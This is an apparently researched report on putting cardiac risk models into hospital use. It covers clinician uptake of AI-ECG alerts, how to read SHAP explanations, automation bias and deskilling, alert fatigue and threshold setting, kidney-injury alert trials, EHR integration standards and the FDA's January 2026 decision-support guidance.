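The doctors' own ratings seem to have been more informative than the model's scores. Only one of the patients they rated as mild risk died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, compared with four of the seven or eight they rated as high risk (the paper's tables differ by one patient). All the flagged patients scored above the threshold of −2.19, so a higher score should mean a higher risk. Yet across both groups, the patients who died had an average score of −1.1 and the survivors −0.4. Mahendraker and colleagues describe this as a link between death and the "absolute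 value" of the score. Unless there is a sign error somewhere, the model gave lower risks, on average, to the flagged patients who died than to those who lived, and the doctors' unanimous agreement with the flags did not reveal this.

EAGLE, a randomised trial that Mayo Clinic ran in 2019 and 2020, shows how much clinicians differ in their response to the same model. It took place in primary care, but it is useful here because few hospital studies measure this variation. An AI model used ECGs to flag patients who probably had a low ejection fraction, and an email suggested that their clinician consider an ultrasound scan of the heart. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, report new diagnoses of low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose clinicians saw the model's results and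 1.6% of the others. Mayo Clinic Platform gives scan rates of 49.6% and 38.1% for the two groups, which must refer to flagged patients, because overall use of scans was similar. So about half of the flagged patients did not have a scan even when their clinician received the recommendation.

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, compared 41 "high adopters" with the other 124 clinicians who received results. According to Cardiovascular Business, high adopters were those who ordered a heart scan at least 64.3% of the time when the model recommended one. They diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the other clinicians. Mayo Clinic, which holds a patent on the technology, says high adopters tended to have less experience with complex patients, while age, gender and years of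 experience made no significant difference.

High adopters ordered 35% more scans for flagged patients than low adopters did, according to AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF*. If they found twice as many cases, each scan was about 1.5 times as likely to find one. Either their patients were different or they were better at choosing whom to scan. The trial did not randomise clinicians to be high or low adopters, so it can't show which explanation is right or establish that low adopters missed half of their cases.

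Some clinicians had sensible reasons for not following the model. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) spoke to 29 clinicians from the five teams that followed it most and the five that followed it least. One said they began to disregard the results because the first few flagged patients were already known to have heart disease. Another doubted a result for a patient with end-stage liver failure. Several were unsure whether they should act on an ECG that someone else had ordered. The researchers found no prominent differences in views between the two groups of teams, so attitudes to AI probably don't explain much of the gap in uptake.

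Counting only whether clinicians took the recommended action can also miss other responses to a prediction. In the hospital trial *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, alerts did not increase the number of scans, but doctors did ask cardiologists to see high-risk patients more often. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, an August 2026 review, reports that this improved the yield of the scans. Neither the hospital trial nor EAGLE was designed to show whether patients did better.

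### What a SHAP value means

Developers often try to earn trust by explaining predictions, and SHAP, the method used in CHARP, is a common choice for models based on patient records. It starts from the model's average prediction and adds the patient's inputs one at a time, noting how much each one changes the prediction. For inputs not yet added, it averages over values seen in other patients. Because the result depends on the order, SHAP takes the average over all possible orders:

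SHAP value of an input = average over all orders of (prediction after adding it − prediction before adding it)

Suppose a model with two inputs has an average prediction of 10%. For one patient, it predicts 22% from NT-proBNP alone, 14% from creatinine alone and 30% from both.

| Order | Change from NT-proBNP | Change from creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP first | 12 points | 8 points |
| Creatinine first | 16 points | 4 points |
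| Average (SHAP value) | 14 points | 6 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 20 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. A doctor can use them to see which facts moved the prediction and by how much, but not what would happen to the patient if someone changed those facts. For example, a drug that cleared NT-proBNP from the blood without relieving the strain on the heart would lower the predicted risk but leave the patient just as ill.

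Treatments can be even more misleading. Doctors give large doses of diuretics to patients with severe fluid overload, so a model may associate a large dose with a high risk of death. A doctor who thought the dose was causing the risk might reduce it and make the patient worse. SHAP can also divide the effect of one underlying problem among several related inputs. If a model uses both creatinine and urea, neither may rank near the top, even when poor kidney function is the main reason for the prediction.

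Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German clinicians, 12 of them cardiologists, three kinds of explanation for one prediction of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, although seven were unsure at some point what the values meant. One cardiologist said that the SHAP chart would influence drug dosing, which comes close to reading it as a list of causes. Nine commented favourably on what the chart conveyed about the model's accuracy. But SHAP values contain no information about accuracy, and the chart for a badly wrong prediction looks just as orderly.

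A second kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, lists changes to the inputs that would lower the predicted risk. Several clinicians thought it could point to treatments. Others thought using it that way could be dangerous, and one cardiologist warned that it might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin level. Six of the 15 clinicians at first misread the changed values as measurements taken over time.

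### Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

With an explanation, a doctor can check the reasons for a prediction against the patient. If the main reason is a very high potassium level and the doctor knows that the blood sample was damaged, they can discount the prediction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice than those who saw none.

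An explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would be a reason to rethink. That is reasonable if plausible explanations usually accompany correct predictions. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model, but they overruled its errors less often.

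A 2023 experiment published in JAMA, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose heart failure in patients with obesity. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which for biased models were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

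| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible but not established. The explanations were heatmaps on images, so the result may not apply exactly to a list of SHAP values. Clinicians treating real patients also have more information than a written case contains.

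Clinicians may not examine an explanation more closely when they need it most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), intensive care doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, using safe and unsafe AI recommendations that came with explanations. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the explanations beside them. How much they looked at an explanation was also not clearly related to how useful they said it was. This is a reason for caution about interview studies that ask clinicians which explanation they prefer, including the one by Haas and colleagues.

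*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a February 2026 review, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made incorrect advice more likely to be accepted. Hospitals therefore can't assume that an explanation will keep doctors from following a wrong prediction, though it may still be worth showing one to help them find incorrect inputs.

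### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, has cited this risk in its guidance on decision support.

In an early study, *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 junior doctors to interpret ECGs with and without readings from conventional, rule-based software. When the software was wrong, 68% of the doctors' answers agreed with its error if they had seen its reading, compared with 35% if they hadn't. Seeing the readings still raised their overall accuracy from 49% to 55%.

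Experience does not reliably help clinicians judge when to trust a prediction. The February 2026 review found that senior clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior ones, perhaps because juniors have more to gain from it. But clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A senior doctor who is sceptical of every recommendation will avoid some of the model's errors but also lose some of its benefit.

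Clinicians do not necessarily correct their trust in a model as they see more patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments in which physicians saw an AI system's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment, and then saw the outcome. The physicians struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. The researchers did not tell them whether the system had been validated, so some may have assumed it was reliable. Hospital doctors get even weaker feedback, because they may never learn that a patient died six months after discharge.

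Clinicians who use AI also risk losing skill, which shows only when the software is unavailable. The clearest measurement is from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared procedures done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall.

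Finding a polyp is a visual skill that doctors practise many times a week, while estimating a heart patient's risk is slower and draws on more kinds of information. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different. The danger is probably greatest for junior doctors who see the model's figure before they have learned to estimate risk themselves.

### What improves reliance

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Useful features included relevant explanations, indications of the AI's confidence, and feedback on its performance. But three of the 11 studies also reported over-reliance or a similar bias. A feature that helped in one experiment also may not help with a different model.

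The evidence for showing uncertainty is encouraging, but what a hospital should display depends on the source of the uncertainty. A risk of 20% already reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but the doctor can't tell from it that the ejection fraction was missing or that the model was trained on few similar patients. A short warning about either problem would give the doctor a specific reason to check.

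*Training* can correct simple misunderstandings. In the interviews by Haas and colleagues, a brief explanation cleared up confusion about the SHAP chart. But training has to reach people when they need it. Clinicians in EAGLE remembered hearing about the tool at meetings and by email but could not recall the details when their first result arrived, and some had never watched the training video.

General AI training does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from bad chatbot advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received chatbot advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether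 the training reduced the harm from the errors.

Showing clinicians local accuracy figures is still mainly a recommendation, but a sensible one, because clinicians rarely see enough outcomes to judge a model themselves. One of the heart-pump cardiologists also asked for repeated revalidation. A figure such as "of the 250 patients flagged here last year, 70 died within six months" is easier to use than an AUROC. It would help most if the hospital also named the groups in which the model does badly, since clinicians can't tell from an average which predictions to overrule.

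Asking doctors for their own estimate before they see the model's prediction could be useful in routine care as well as in trials. There is less evidence for doing this in routine care, but it would keep doctors practised at estimating risk and let the hospital measure how often they change their minds after seeing the prediction. To find out whether those changes are for the better, the hospital could test doctors on past cases with known outcomes, include some deliberately wrong predictions, and count how many of those the doctors reject.

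## How can a prediction reach the clinician without causing alert fatigue?

Clinicians can respond to only so many alerts, even when they trust the model. Beyond that number, they risk alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts, including useful ones, after seeing too many. The number of alerts a model produces depends mostly on how common the event is and on the risk threshold that triggers an alert, so a hospital can estimate it before turning the alerts on.

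Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients a day and 3% of them, or six, will have the event. The table compares two thresholds for the same model.

| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 97% |
| Correct alerts | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| False alarms | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| All alerts | 33.9 | 8.8 |
| Share of alerts that are correct (PPV) | 14% | 34% |
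| Events missed | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The higher threshold removes about three quarters of the alerts, but the model then misses half of the events. The lower threshold adds about 25 alerts a day, of which only 1.8 are correct. That is 7%, compared with 14% for all alerts at that threshold, and it means staff have to check 14 more patients to find one more event. By net benefit, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if the hospital would accept about 13 false alarms for each additional correct alert.

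### Setting the threshold by what staff can handle

A hospital can also set the alert threshold according to how many patients its staff can assess. Suppose a team of nurses can assess 15 flagged patients a day, at 20 minutes each. The analysts take the scores stored during the silent run and find the threshold that would have flagged about 15 patients a day.

The average number of alerts has to be well below 15 a day, because the daily number varies. If alerts occur independently of each other, a threshold that produces an average of 15 a day will produce more than 15 on about four days in ten. With an average of nine, that happens on about one day in 50.

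The analysts then look up the sensitivity at that threshold. If missing half of the events is unacceptable, the hospital needs more staff, a quicker first check or a better model. Lowering the threshold without any of these changes would leave some flagged patients waiting, including some who are about to have the event.

A flagged patient can also produce many alerts. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, recorded 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each, including alerts that the software logged without displaying. The software triggered an alert whenever a clinician opened the patient's record, unless that clinician had responded to one in the previous 48 hours. At that rate, 34 flagged patients a day would produce almost 1,300 alerts.

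### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override an alert when they close it without doing what it recommends. Most published override rates are for drug warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) cites rates above 90% for medication alerts.

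*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, from October 2026, cites a large academic health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month for inpatients. Clinicians spent about 71 hours on them in total, or less than five seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read a risk estimate and check it against the patient.

To detect alert fatigue, hospitals should measure how often clinicians override correct alerts. A high override rate across all alerts does not prove fatigue, because if only 14% of alerts are correct, a clinician with perfect judgement would override the other 86%.

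The evidence that repeated alerts make clinicians less attentive is weaker than commonly believed. The December 2025 review describes research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient encounter. But patients who trigger many alerts also tend to have complicated problems, which leave less time for each alert and may explain some of the effect. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (February 2026), 20 junior doctors in Australia described missing some alerts and processing others superficially, using mental shortcuts.

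In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) found no sign that their alert worked less well for clinicians who had already seen it many times. But the alert's effect was small to begin with, so a decline would have been hard to detect.

Clinicians respond to some alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review from October 2025, found that prescribing improved in 8 of 13 randomised trials and in 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs, such as before-and-after comparisons, which probably exaggerate the benefit. Only two of the randomised trials reported that patients did better, and ten did not report patient outcomes.

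### The kidney-injury alert trial

An unnecessary alert may do more harm than wasting a few seconds. One reason to think so is a 2021 trial in which Wilson and colleagues tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. This problem is common in cardiac patients, and 44% of the people in the trial had heart failure.

The trial ran at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. When a patient's creatinine rose by a set amount, the software randomised the patient to alerts or usual care. The alert reported a kidney injury that had already happened, so false alarms were rare. It linked to suggested tests but gave no advice specific to the patient.

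Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians did notice the alerts, since they ordered intravenous fluids for slightly more patients in the alert group (38.4% compared with 34.8%) and recorded the diagnosis more often.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
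|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the usual care group. This difference is worth taking seriously because the death rate with usual care was the same as two years before the trial, so the alert group was the unusual one. The relative risk was also still 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31) after adjustment for differences between the patients.

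However, the researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, and they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The planned comparison gave a p-value of 0.05 for deaths, while the later split gave 0.001. Overall, 8.9% of patients died in each group, so about 27 fewer deaths at the other four hospitals offset the roughly 27 extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals. Chance can easily produce such a pattern when researchers split a null result into subgroups.

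Nobody has found a mechanism for the deaths either. Wilson and colleagues checked whether fluids, drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts explained them, and none did. The trial therefore does not support the idea that alert fatigue caused the deaths. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care or push them into unnecessary action. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, but also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their evidence allows.

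### What later studies found about kidney alerts

Later evidence makes harm on that scale look less likely, although it does not establish what happened at the two hospitals. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies that reported deaths, including the Yale trial, and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) with alerts. Patients with alerts had dialysis more often (relative risk 1.16, 1.05 to 1.28), possibly because more of them saw a kidney specialist, but Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of that result as very low.

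*Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury on healthcare*, an October 2025 preprint by Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, compares patients just below and just above the threshold for alerts in Wales. Most of these alerts fire when creatinine has risen by 50%. Patients with a rise of 49% or 51% are practically the same, but those at 51% are much more likely to trigger an alert, so the comparison is close to a randomised trial. In hospital patients, the estimated effect of alerts on one-year mortality was +1.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.1 to 4.7.

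Xie and colleagues report no sign of the harm seen in non-teaching hospitals, but the subgroups they list do not include teaching status. In seven of the eight Welsh health boards, the alert was only a line of text under the blood result, so the findings are weak evidence about pop-ups.

Other researchers have tried adding an action to the alert. Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested an alert that named drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients, compared with 55.9% without alerts. Fewer patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse (23.1% compared with 25.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert with a set of recommended steps for 2,208 patients in China, which changed the patients'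 care but not their outcomes.

KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page mentions new recommendations on electronic alerts in the 2026 draft of the international guideline. According to *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology* (September 2026), the draft emphasizes a standard response to an alert rather than the alert alone.

A health system that introduces alerts at several hospitals should count deaths at each hospital separately. The safety board in the Yale trial looked only at combined figures, which would not have shown the difference between hospitals.

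### Heart failure alerts from implanted devices

Cardiology departments already receive a stream of risk alerts from pacemakers and defibrillators. One algorithm, HeartLogic, combines heart sounds, breathing, chest fluid, night-time heart rate and activity into a daily index that rises when heart failure worsens. An alert starts when the index crosses 16 and ends only when it falls below 6. The gap between these thresholds prevents repeated alerts when the index hovers around 16.

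In *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm*, Llewellyn, Goode and colleagues (2025) followed 212 patients at Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital for a year. The algorithm's index crossed its alert threshold 197 times, or 0.95 times per patient-year. Of these alerts, 57 (29%) came with worsening heart failure. Another 44 had a different medical explanation or led to some action. The other 96 had no medical explanation and led to no action.

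All 15 hospital admissions for heart failure happened during an alert, a sensitivity of 100%, but with so few admissions the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 78%. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether responding to alerts prevented any admissions. One of the researchers works for the manufacturer, Boston Scientific.

The study is more useful for showing how much work the alerts involved. Specialist nurses reviewed the alerts once a week and phoned a patient if the alert lasted longer than a week or the data showed something significant, such as an abnormal rhythm. This took 257 hours a year, or about five hours a week. Weekly review is reasonable here because the average alert lasted 36 days.

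An earlier programme at the same hospital avoided alert fatigue. *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* (Garner, Lunt and colleagues, 2022) describes 367 high-risk alerts in 188 patients with Medtronic devices over two years. A link nurse at the hospital shared the work with 40 nurses in eight community teams. Staff reached the patient after 83% of alerts, and about a third needed no action.

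The workload was light, but some nurses saw so few alerts that they became unfamiliar with the procedure. Garner and colleagues put the average at fewer than five alerts per nurse per year. However, only 24% of the patients were under a community team, and the link nurse contacted the rest, so each community nurse would have had about one alert a year if alerts were spread evenly among patients. One or two people who handle all the alerts are more likely to stay familiar with the procedure.

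EMPOWER, a randomised trial in Philadelphia, used home scales and electronic pill bottles instead of implanted devices. When a patient gained three pounds in a day or five pounds in three days, or missed a pill, staff followed up and then alerted the patient's usual clinician. *Qualitative Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Intervention for Managing Heart Failure* (Klaiman, Ianotte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 3,500 alerts for 237 patients, or about 15 per patient over a year, compared with one a year for HeartLogic.

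More than 60% of the EMPOWER alerts concerned patients without symptoms, and clinicians responded to fewer than 30% of those. All 16 clinicians interviewed said the alerts fitted into their routine. However, some found the number overwhelming, and all felt only a few needed action. They had no guideline on how to respond to weight gain without symptoms, so some phoned every patient and others phoned only those with symptoms. The trial found no effect on readmissions or deaths.

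### Four ways to deliver a prediction

An interruptive alert is only one option. The table compares it with three others.

| Delivery | Who acts | When | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert (pop-up) | Whoever opens the record | At once, but only after someone opens the record | Concentration on the task in hand |
| Passive display, such as a column in a patient list | Anyone who looks | When they next look | Patients whose risk nobody notices |
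| Daily worklist | A named nurse or doctor | At a fixed time | Up to a day's warning |
| Message to a specialist team | A team that may not know the patient | Within minutes or hours, if the team is on duty | The specialists' time, and knowledge of the patient |

**Interruptive alerts** make most sense when the person who sees them is about to make the decision they concern. In PROMPT-HF, for example, clinicians were already on the order screen. In the 2021 kidney trial, the alert for a typical patient reached seven clinicians, so it may have been unclear who should act, as it was in PROMPT-AHF.

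**Passive displays** don't interrupt clinicians, so they suit predictions that can wait, such as CHARP's two-year risk. But people forget to look at them. One EMPOWER clinician pointed out that not everyone regularly checks the part of the record where alerts arrive.

The study by Xie and colleagues is the best direct comparison of passive and active alerts. One Welsh health board added a phone call from the laboratory and a checklist to the passive text. Alerts there raised the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis of kidney injury by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 5.9 across Wales. Staff also repeated the blood test more often, but deaths and readmissions did not change. Because only one health board made phone calls, local habits could explain some of the difference.

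**A daily worklist** lets one person see all the flagged patients and start with those at highest risk. For a model of six-month mortality in suspected ACS, a list at 07:30 could help the team plan that day's angiography. A daily list would work badly for a model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours. If scores can cross the threshold at any time, patients would wait an average of 12 hours to appear on the list, half of the warning time.

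A specialist team can check a prediction before it reaches ward staff. *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (Wilson, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach in 4,003 patients. A doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each new case of kidney injury and wrote recommendations, usually within about an hour of its onset. Ward staff carried out 34% of the recommendations within a day, compared with 24% in the control group, where staff did not see them. Deaths, dialysis and worsening kidney injury were no less common with the team's advice, although 78% of the clinicians surveyed found it helpful.

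Wilson lists four situations in which no alert can work: the clinician already knows about the problem, does not care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference to the patient. Changing how the alert is delivered can help with the first three at most, because it cannot make an ineffective treatment work.

A hospital can deliver predictions in several forms at once. In the example at the start of this section, a nurse could get a message about each of the nine patients a day above the higher threshold, while the other 25 go on a worklist. Almost two patients a day on that list would go on to have the event, so someone needs time to read it.

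### How a model connects to the health record

Hospitals often run a model on a separate server, which has to get data from the EHR and send back the result. Two standards, FHIR and CDS Hooks, cover most of this exchange. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a common format for health data. A blood result in FHIR can include the test, patient, value, unit and time. CDS Hooks defines points in a clinician's work, called hooks, at which the EHR contacts outside software. Examples include opening a patient's record and signing an order.

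For a patient with suspected ACS, the exchange might go like this:

1. A doctor opens the record, and the EHR sends the server the patient's identifier and some of the data.
2. The server uses FHIR to request anything else it needs, such as the latest creatinine.
3. The model calculates the risk.
4. The server returns a "card", a short message such as "Predicted six-month mortality: 7%", perhaps with a suggested order.
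5. The EHR displays the card, either as a pop-up or at the side of the screen.

If the risk is below the threshold, the server can return no card. All of this happens while the doctor is working, so it has to be fast. These hooks depend on someone using the record, so a model that monitors patients overnight has to run on a schedule or whenever a new result arrives.

Data that meet the standards can still mean different things in different hospitals. Two hospitals can both send a valid "arrival time" even though one records when the ambulance arrived and the other records when a nurse first assessed the patient. Local staff still have to check each input.

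### When an input is missing or the system is down

If the creatinine result is not back yet, the software can fill in a value using the same rule as in testing, use an older result up to a stated age, or withhold the score. The screen should show which of these it has done. If the score is withheld, a message such as "No score: creatinine missing" lets the doctor know what to do, and avoids a blank space that can easily be mistaken for low risk.

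Sometimes a missing value cannot change the patient's risk category. If a patient's other seven GRACE inputs add up to more than 140 points, the patient is at high risk whatever the creatinine is. For other models, the software can calculate the risk with a low and a high plausible value and show the prediction if both results fall on the same side of the threshold.

An unresponsive model server is harder to notice than a complete EHR failure, because the EHR may show no card, just as it does for a low-risk patient. A stalled data feed may be worse, since the model keeps producing normal-looking scores from old results. Showing the time of the newest data beside each score helps clinicians notice this.

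Counting alerts is a simple check for both. If a system averages nine alerts a day, a day with none would occur by chance about once in 20 years, so someone should investigate the same day. The Yale researchers reviewed such counts every week. They once noticed impossible time values, all on one day, and the laboratory confirmed that it had corrected faulty creatinine results that day. Too many alerts can also indicate a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (August 2025) describes a search for faulty alerts that began with the pop-ups that appeared most often without anyone acting on them.

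A planned EHR upgrade can also stop alerts, as one did for two weeks in the 2021 kidney trial. Staff need to know when this happens, especially if they rely on the model to find patients at risk. They can calculate a GRACE score on paper during an outage, but not the output of a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, so a hospital that uses such a model needs a simpler score as a backup.

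## When is a risk model a medical device in the United States?

Whether a risk model is a device depends mainly on which data it analyses, how soon the predicted event could happen, and whether a clinician has the time and information to check the prediction. A model that analyses an ECG waveform is a device, and so is one that warns of a cardiac event in the next 24 hours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers a model that estimates risk over months or years from ordinary records to be a device, but since January 2026 it has said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules on many such models.

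### The four criteria

Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria, paraphrased here from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
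2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The wording leaves much open to interpretation, so the FDA publishes guidance on how it reads each criterion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding.

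Under the first criterion, the FDA defines a pattern as a series of repeated measurements. An ECG waveform is a pattern, but a single blood pressure or potassium result is not. The FDA describes a continuum between the two, and its examples suggest roughly how frequent measurements must be to count as a pattern. It treats both hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and a series of troponin results over 24 hours as patterns. It does not object under this criterion to software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure.

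Under the second criterion, medical information means information that clinicians discuss when making a decision, or whose relevance is supported by accepted sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An ECG report with a doctor's description of an abnormal rhythm qualifies, but the ECG trace itself does not.

The third criterion allows software to offer a list of options, such as guideline treatments for a patient's stage of heart failure. Software does not meet this criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction, or if it gives its recommendations to patients.

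To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The output should also show which values are missing or unexpected. Machine learning is acceptable if the developer explains it adequately. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure.

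### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so such a score failed the third criterion. Read literally, that statement made almost any cardiac risk calculator a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA has now deleted it.

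The FDA introduced enforcement discretion, a stated choice not to enforce device rules on a product that still counts as a device, without saying that risk scores meet the third criterion. This discretion applies when software meets the other three criteria and "only one option is clinically appropriate". The last condition fits risk scores poorly, since a predicted risk of 12% is not a treatment option. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, refers to one clinically appropriate "output", which makes more sense. The examples make clear that the FDA means to include some risk scores.

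The FDA also moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger see little practical effect, because software for urgent decisions was already a device. But the move matters for enforcement discretion, which is available only if software fails the third criterion alone. Software that makes urgent predictions also fails the fourth, so it does not qualify.

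### The FDA's cardiac examples

The table combines examples from the guidance with the reasons given there and in the webinar slides. BNP is a blood marker closely related to NT-proBNP.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP | Enforcement discretion | 3 |
| Does the same for events in the next 24 hours | Device, FDA oversight | 4, as well as 3 |
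| Does the same but adds genomic variants without established relevance | Device, FDA oversight | 1 and 2, as well as 3 |
| Estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Enforcement discretion | 3 |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device, FDA oversight | 4, as well as 3 |
| Detects abnormal rhythms from an ECG waveform | Device, FDA oversight | 1, 2 and 3 |
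| Finds possible heart attacks from reported ST changes and cardiac enzymes | Device, FDA oversight | 3 and 4 |
| Predicts heart failure admission from daily measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure | Device, FDA oversight | 3 and 4 |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say how far ahead a model must predict to qualify for enforcement discretion. The heart failure example makes this harder to guess, because the FDA gives no time horizon but calls the decision time-critical. Warnings of worsening heart failure can leave plenty of time to act, as the HeartLogic alerts in Liverpool did, so a developer can't assume that a few weeks is long enough. A risk of admission over the next year, calculated once at discharge, looks much more like the first example in the table.

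The FDA also counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. This seems to describe the sepsis alerts many hospitals already use, although the FDA does not name any products in its guidance.

### GRACE, CHARP and an AI-ECG alert

The guidance does not mention GRACE, CHARP or the Taiwanese AI-ECG model, so what follows is an interpretation of its text, not an FDA decision.

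Software that calculates the GRACE score fails the third criterion because its output is a specific risk, but it would probably qualify for enforcement discretion. Its inputs are single measurements or facts that staff record, their relevance is well established, and a doctor can check the total against a published table. If the software measured ST deviation from the ECG trace instead of taking it from a doctor's report, it would also fail the first criterion.

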